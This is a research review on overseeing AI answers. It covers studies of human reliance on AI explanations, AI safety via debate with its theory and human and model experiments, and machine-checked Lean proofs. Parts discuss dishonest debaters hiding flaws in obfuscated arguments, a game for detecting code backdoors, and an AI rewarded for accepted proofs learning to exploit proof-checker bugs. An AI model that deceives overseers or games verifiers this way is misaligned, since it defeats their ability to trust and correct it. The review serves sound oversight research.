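Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) tried a different measure of difficulty in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. The same picture may be easy for one person and hard for another, so they recorded electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) while people worked. Their index of mental workload divides the strength of slow "theta" waves at the front of the head by that of "alpha" waves further back, because theta tends to rise and alpha tends to fall as a task becomes more demanding.

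The 34 participants identified objects in noisy photographs, choosing among four options. They first had six seconds to answer alone, then saw the AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time, and answered again. In half the trials, a heatmap also marked the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI. A clustering program sorted each person's decisions into low and high workload. On pictures the researchers had already classed as easy or hard, the program's labels matched theirs 79% of the time, so the measure is useful but rough.

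Overreliance was much higher at high workload, where the odds of resisting a wrong AI answer were about a tenth of those at low workload. Heatmaps had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy at either level. The paper gives identical figures for the heatmaps' main effect on overreliance and on underreliance, so one set is probably a misprint. At low workload, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, with or without heatmaps, but at high workload they did worse than the AI alone.

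This supports the biography study's finding that explanations don't help on hard decisions, but not its finding that they help on easy ones, because here they failed on both. One reason may be that people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which generally reduces overreliance, and little overreliance remained at low workload for a heatmap to remove. Heatmaps may also be poorly suited to exposing errors, since one that highlights the animal in a photograph looks equally sensible whether the AI has called it a dog or a bear.

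### Must people know the answer to check it?

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues dispute the common claim that explanations add little on easy tasks. People who could have answered correctly sometimes failed to after seeing the AI's answer, and highlights seem to have helped some of them notice the mistake. Easy tasks differ in how much explanations can help, since people showed almost no overreliance on the AI in the easy mazes.

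Their claim about hard tasks goes further than Fok and Weld's theory requires. A person can often recognise a correct answer without knowing it beforehand. A reader who does not know where Einstein was born can confirm "Ulm" from a trusted text, and a person who cannot solve a large maze can still follow a highlighted path. The maze and biography results are compatible because a highlighted path contains new information that settles the question, whereas highlighted words in an ambiguous biography only point to text the reader has already seen.

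In a small test of this view, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students whether given answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. Language models that had to judge immediately, without working through the problem, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when given the reasoning. The reasoning therefore helped the models, which could not judge the answers unaided, but not the students. This is the opposite of what one would expect if explanations helped only those who already knew the answer, although the gain was in models, not people.

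Zhang, Buchner and colleagues discuss tasks that are hard because people lack knowledge. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people rely on the AI more appropriately only on the task they knew more about.

### Explanations for easy decisions, other help for hard ones

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues suggest using explanations where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. The best evidence from working moderators is about speed. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found that generic explanations, which moderators often ignored, made them no faster, while structured ones cut decision time by 7.4%. That reduction is useful when the workload is large, but it doesn't show that moderators caught more errors.

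For hard decisions, both of Zhang's groups recommend helping people make the decision instead of explaining how the AI reached its answer. Some researchers have given doctors references to the medical literature, which doctors also use to check each other's suggestions. Others built a system that quickly directs pathologists to the regions of an image worth examining, without classifying them as cancerous or not.

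*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) contains the most developed proposal along these lines. Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends that opinion. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 which friend they preferred, and only three chose Bluster. But current systems behave like Bluster, and Miller argues that this fixes people's attention on a single option. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", need not recommend anything.

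Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three plausible diagnoses out of seven possible ones. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, and the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location and colour, scarring, occasional bleeding) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching, a recent change of colour). The doctor can do the same for the other diagnoses before deciding. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. He intends the approach for infrequent decisions with substantial stakes, where people have time to explore. He concedes that it will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations.

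Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. For each feature x of a house and each price band h, the system calculated a weight of evidence:

weight = log [P(x given h) / P(x given not h)]

A feature that is twice as common among expensive houses as among others has a ratio of 2, which gives it a positive weight in favour of "high", and a ratio below 1 gives a negative weight. One group saw the AI's answer and the weights for it, while another saw the weights for all three price bands but no answer. When the AI was wrong, the first group gave the same answer as the AI 73.9% of the time and the second group 53.3%. When the AI was right, the first group gave a different answer 17.8% of the time and the second group 24.4%. Taking people's confidence into account, the second group's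 forecasts were also slightly better.

These figures favour Miller's approach partly because the researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them. By the accuracy formula for two-option tasks, the same changes in acceptance would lower accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. With three options the threshold would be lower, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. Misleading evidence also still misled people. For one expensive house the weights pointed firmly to "medium", and everyone chose it. Showing evidence for every option spreads people's attention across the options, but they still have to judge whether the evidence is sound.

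Later tests have had mixed results. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Their accuracy was about the same with and without AI recommendations. But people required less evidence to say a theme was present when they saw a recommendation, and they required the least when it came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation required roughly as much as people with no AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

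In emergencies, recommendations may be worth keeping. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 clinicians to make decisions under time pressure in simulated cases of injured children. Compared with no AI, a summary of the patient's information followed by a recommendation significantly raised the odds of a correct decision, by 80%, while a summary alone did not significantly improve decisions. However, the difference between the two kinds of help was not significant, and clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation in only 15 of 306 decisions.

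Some of these clinicians said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop and think. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports something similar among pilots deciding where to divert a flight. Recommendation-based support narrowed their thinking and increased overreliance, but a recommendation was useful when it confirmed or challenged a choice they had already made. An overseer who has no idea what the answer might be would gain little from this, because people must be able to form an opinion before a recommendation can challenge it.

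## The view that debate and criticism let people judge answers they could not find

The Munich group concluded that people can verify an answer in an ambiguous case only if they already have a good idea of what it should be. Six years earlier, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed a way for people to judge answers that they could neither find nor check unaided. Two AI systems argue for competing answers and attack each other's arguments. The judge has to assess only the step on which the two sides still disagree at the end, not either argument as a whole.

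The proposal is based on what people can still do as tasks get harder. They can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can judge others that they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip. On even harder tasks, they can't judge the result but might recognise a flaw if another AI system pointed it out. That criticism may contain a mistake they can't see, so they may need a criticism of the criticism, and so on. Debate continues this series until it reaches a point simple enough for the judge to decide.

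### Narrowing the disagreement

In the basic game, two AI debaters each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave more information that was true and useful, and one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues intend the game mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system that has learned to win by being honest could later answer questions without a debate.

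Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only this one line of argument, not every argument for and against every destination. If both sides argue as well as possible, it is good evidence about the rest, because each debater has picked its strongest point at every turn.

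Counting prime numbers shows the mechanism more exactly. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range. The two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is false, and Bob picks a false one. They then do the same with that half:

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Alice's claims for the two halves | Bob disputes |
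|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks a few additions and then whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. With a billion numbers instead of 16, about 30 halvings would reach a single number. The judge could never count all those primes by hand but could still tell which debater is lying.

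### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues state the idea in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve problems. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than P.

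The judge can be modeled as a quick computation H that accepts or rejects an argument about some question. If Alice makes a single statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which are the problems in NP. If Bob can reply with y, the form becomes "is there an x that H still accepts after every possible reply y?" Each further turn adds another "is there" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, a judge who can only do quick computations could in principle decide any problem in PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge can skip most of the transcript, because the number of places the judge must look grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

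These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and that the judge never errs about the final step. Training would also have to bring real systems close to that standard of play. The hope for human judges rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They present the complexity results as analogies and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

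People might be poor judges because they may cling to a false answer they already believe, or may have to rule on ideas they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference in an abstract branch of mathematics. The judge might see that the last line follows from the three before it without knowing what a "functor" is. If people can judge such steps reliably, debate could help with tasks that are hard because people lack the knowledge, as well as those that are hard because they take a lot of effort. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people can do this.

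### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half contains the false claim. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, argue that real debaters often won't. They tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For instance, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the revised rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

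They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but the argument is too long for either to find the flaw. In their simplest example, a huge number is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would need information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute in a reasonable time.

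Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust that trick. The physics arguments were harder to spot. A debater builds one by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats this with more subclaims. Ten such subclaims for a wrong answer would include about five false ones, and the debater doesn't have to know which.

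An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as a dishonest one. It may also be long, and the opponent can insist that it contains an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will nearly every step in the dishonest one. The judge may therefore have to check most of the steps to tell them apart, which is the work that debate was supposed to save.

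Barnes and Christiano conclude that the PSPACE result was too optimistic. If debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that they can verify with that power. They also note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's confidence may come from long experience instead of a chain of reasoning. This is a serious problem for tasks that humans find hard because they lack knowledge.

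### The prover–estimator reply

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest side can win with a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to avoid this requirement by giving the two sides different jobs (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025).

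Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on whether she is right and on how large Bob's error was.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point, so hiding flaws this way gains her almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward very low, using computation comparable to hers, as long as each step contains only a few subclaims.

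An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ·ε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn that majority, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If a randomly chosen quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a proof that fails if any one of its thousand steps fails, small risks can add up across the steps, so ρ is 1,000. The reward that the theorem guarantees an honest Alice shrinks rapidly as ρ grows.

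The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated false ones. This caution answers only half of the objection, since it stops dishonest debaters from benefiting from obfuscation but still excludes many long, delicate arguments that are correct. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also corrected an error in their main theorem caused by their definition of stability.

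### What if the AI's advantage is knowledge?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question whether complexity classes should be used at all. An AI system is a computer, so it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems that are hard for all computers. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, it has probably learned which cases occur in nature. Superhuman AI may therefore differ from people mainly in what it has learned. In this report's terms, debate theory has mostly modelled tasks that are hard because they take a lot of effort, while many important tasks may be hard because people lack the knowledge.

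Earlier proofs also assume that both debaters know exactly how the judge will decide. Lechner and colleagues instead model debaters who have to learn this over a series of questions. For each question, the debaters propose an answer, hold a debate and hear the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

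They also show that a judge's errors can do more damage in debate than in ordinary learning from labelled examples, where k wrong labels need not cause many more than k extra mistakes in the long run. In some cases, a learner trained by debate makes d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but a number proportional to d times k if the judge errs k times. A judge who is wrong only occasionally could thus produce a system that is wrong much more often. These are worst cases for debate as a training method. They don't show whether debate helps a person with the decision at hand, which is what most experiments have measured.

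### Early experiments with hidden texts

Experimenters have to know the right answer to score a debate, so none of the experiments described here used questions beyond human ability. Each made the task hard in some other way. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for greater intelligence. In their own small test, an image classifier judged debates about images of handwritten digits. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen pixels. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, and 74.4% of the time if not.

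The first tests on people were less encouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, so the difficulty came from the amount of reading. Some people also saw short passages that others had picked from the story, and some saw these passages with a written argument for each of two answers. The passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. The two writers had worked separately, so neither responded to the other's argument, and Parrish and colleagues suggest that debate may need rebuttals. In a follow-up, adding a second round of arguments did not help significantly either.

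In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judge. Most of their debaters were experienced members of a university debating team. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop the debate.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison to debate. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. This represents a worst case of training AI systems on human ratings, where raters can't tell true answers from false ones and so reward whatever sounds true. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two methods.

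Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same collection of stories:

| Experiment and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |
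| Khan and colleagues, language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AI debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments each time and keeping the one that a model of the judge rated highest. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This supports the central claim for these stories, since persuasive skill helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer.

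Hiding the story from the judge creates an unusual kind of difficulty. Anyone could answer the questions by reading the story, so the judge lacks the text, not expertise or ability, and a genuine quotation supplies part of that text. Khan and colleagues also kept only questions that readers of the whole story found unambiguous. Their results therefore don't conflict with the Munich group's claim, which concerned ambiguous texts that people could already see in full.

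Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much the benefit of debate depended on hiding the text from the judge. They used language models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Some tasks were hard for the judge only because it was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate did better than consultancy on all nine. It also clearly did better than a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but its advantage was small or absent on the other tasks. Judges who were given the hidden text did better than those who watched a debate about it.

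Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. When a single consultant argued for its choice, the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judge was much better at noticing wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Criticism without a debate

In the simplest version of this idea, one AI system only points out faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for flaws in summaries, a task that is hard mainly because it takes effort. They found more flaws when they could see a model's criticisms, and they took only slightly longer. The number of minor flaws they found increased most, but the number of serious flaws increased too. They then rated the summaries lower, but finding more flaws doesn't by itself show that people became better at telling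 good summaries from bad.

The obvious risk is that a critic will invent a problem and an overseer who believes it will reject a correct answer. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then compared criticisms of it. One criticism might describe a serious bug correctly but also make a false claim, while another might contain no errors but mention only trivial points, so the contractors rated thoroughness separately from whether a criticism included invented bugs or nitpicks. Such criticisms helped people find bugs, but the critics also invented some problems.

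### Recent tests on people

Later experiments used questions about the real world instead of hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19, which were hard to judge mainly because people lacked the relevant knowledge. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The AI systems argued from scientific sources and cited them.

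Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats people's attachment to their existing beliefs as a general challenge for scalable oversight, but in this experiment debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about seven points. Participants remained overconfident after debates, though less so than after consultancies.

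Rahman and colleagues' breakdown of the consultancy results shows how much they depend on the consultant being wrong half the time. When it argued for the truth, people's accuracy rose from about 62% to 84%. When it argued for a falsehood, accuracy fell from about 61% to 37%. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, consultancy would give better results than debate did. The comparison therefore favours debate for an AI system that may well be deceiving people, but not necessarily for an ordinary assistant that is usually right.

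Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, so the questions were again hard because the judges lacked knowledge. They also made sure that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

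The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people took part in this condition, in which case a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes after the debate gave a somewhat better score of 62.5%. Group discussion after reading the debate added nothing. Even the best of these scores would seldom be good enough for an overseer who must decide whether to act on an answer.

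Weaker AI models gained less as judges. In the tests where the experimenters hadn't told the models what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This doesn't show that people are better judges than AI models, because most of the models already knew far more of the answers than the people did, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

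*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also bears on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. People talked with language models that argued for true or false claims. When people were unsure of the answer beforehand, falsehoods persuaded them as well as truths did. Truth had an advantage only when people were already confident of it, and the advantage was smaller for language models than for human persuaders. These were conversations, not debates, so an opponent's rebuttals might still restore the advantage. But the results suggest that people who don't know the answer can't count on false arguments being less persuasive.

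### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The experiments described so far do not show whether debate helps a judge who can already see everything relevant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with language models on programming problems and puzzles about patterns in grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and the task was hard because the judge was less capable than the model that proposed the solution. On the puzzles, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

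One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and another copy could agree or disagree. The consultancy condition had no critic, but the proposer still defended its own solution. This comparison is fairer than the usual kind because the experimenters did not choose which answer a model had to argue for. Recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones counted equally towards the score.

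Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models (though by only 7 points for one of these pairs when the instructions were simpler) and made no clear difference for the other two. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones they rejected stayed about the same. In the accuracy formula, b fell and a barely changed, which is what one would want from an explanation.

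Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held for the successful pairs but not for the others. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less often once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the hypothesis makes sense. A good critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, and a judge can test that input without being able to write the program. Rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit.

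### As the capability gap grows

A critic better than the judge helps only if it is also good enough to catch the system being overseen. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied oversight as a contest between a system and a weaker overseer. They measured how performance changed with general ability in four games, including debate and finding a hidden "backdoor" in code. They rated ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much.

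They used these measurements to calculate how often oversight would succeed at a gap of 400 points if trusted models oversaw a stronger model, which then helped oversee the next. The success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, and it was lower for stronger systems. Difficulty here meant the gap between models, and the experimenters could tell who had won each game.

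Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend, with judges becoming more accurate as the debaters became stronger, and Kenton and colleagues saw a smaller effect in the same direction. The results are compatible because both debaters improved together in those experiments. Irving and colleagues had warned that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. They proposed using two copies of the same model, which closes the gap between the debaters but leaves the gap between them and the human judge.

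## The view that tests and machine-checked proofs should replace explanations beyond human ability

Even in a debate between equals, a human judge must rule correctly on the last disputed step. Some researchers would rather not depend on the overseer following the reasoning. In their view, nobody needs to understand how the AI found an answer if it has passed a check that a wrong answer would have failed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, states that a discovery is trustworthy precisely when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgement, decides what counts.

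People already rely on checks like this. A driver who can't read a wiring diagram can still turn the key and hear whether the engine starts. Machine-checked proofs are the strongest form of this idea, because a test covers only the cases someone tries, while a proof can cover every case, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

### How a computer checks a proof

Much of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura first developed in 2013 to prove computer code correct. Definitions, the statement of a theorem and its proof must all be written in Lean's language. A part of the program called the kernel then checks the proof and accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and what came before by one of a fixed set of rules.

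An old trick shows how this differs from reading a proof in prose. Suppose a = b.

- Multiply both sides by a, so a² = ab.
- Subtract b², so a² − b² = ab − b².
- Factorise, so (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
- Cancel (a − b), so a + b = b.

One false proof that 2 = 1 sets a and b to 1 and, in its last step, divides by a − b, which is zero. Fluent writing can make this error easy to miss. In Lean, the rule for cancelling a factor also requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. No such proof exists for a − b, so the kernel rejects the argument however fluently it is written.

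An overseer who accepts a machine-checked proof has to trust only the proof checker's kernel and the formal statement, however strange the AI's route to the proof, though either the kernel or the statement can be wrong.

The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, but it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a fault in the kernel, as de Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of the report. The release notes from Lean (2026) add that a separate checker, nanoda, did not share the fault. But nanoda had recently had a different bug, and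 Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Such proofs are unlikely to arise by accident, but an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might learn to produce them, so it makes sense to run several independent checkers and keep them up to date.

Errors in the formal statement are harder to guard against. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous mistakes leave a statement true but empty or too weak. An AI could easily prove that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are none.

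### Three cases from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words, which would take a person roughly 700 years to read day and night at ordinary speed. Nobody has to read them, because the Lean check applies to the finished proof.

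According to Quanta Magazine, the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can repeat the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics. Repeating a check may take a large computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores.

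The kernel establishes that the formal Navier–Stokes theorem is true, but people still had to work out which question it answers, and that requires knowing the subject. The official prize problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. OpenAI's system proved the two in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. That resolves the prize problem, but it doesn't show that a fluid can break down with no outside force.

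This kind of judgement mattered more for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's system produced a Lean proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the computer check settled whether the proof was valid. The hard question for the committee was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described the work as comparing the definitions and problem statements with those standard in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

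They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. Lean could not have revealed either problem, because the weaker theorem was true and a proof checker doesn't check attribution.

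The third case concerns software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

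According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the researchers automatically turned existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. No amount of fuzzing could establish that, because there are too many possible inputs to test. The number of possible one-kilobyte files alone has nearly 2,500 digits. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

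The proofs apply to compiled code, the instructions that a chip runs. Many other proofs cover only a simplified model of a program, which may differ from the program itself. But these proofs are for RISC-V chips, which few laptops or phones use. People also had to decide which properties were worth proving, and a library can be free of crashes and still give wrong results. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults that break unwritten rules about how software should behave and seldom trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For instance, a banking site may run smoothly while showing one customer another's account.

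Sometimes a written specification already exists. Claude also proved, for example, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, follows a published standard. More often, someone has to write the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells software verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specifications and assumptions become the bottleneck.

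The mathematical cases count against the last part of the three-part claim, that overseers cannot check explanations on tasks beyond human ability. A machine-checked proof is also a kind of explanation. Hardly anyone can follow it, but an overseer who understands the formal statement can use it to verify the answer. If the AI fails to find a proof, though, the overseer doesn't learn that the answer is wrong.

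### What people still need to understand

Even reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. This argument doesn't apply to Yang–Mills theory, where a definition that is too loose makes it easier to prove that something exists.

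The words "checked in Lean" can also mislead readers who don't check what the code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. Three of the 722 papers, none of which had Lean code, were later retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker would catch.

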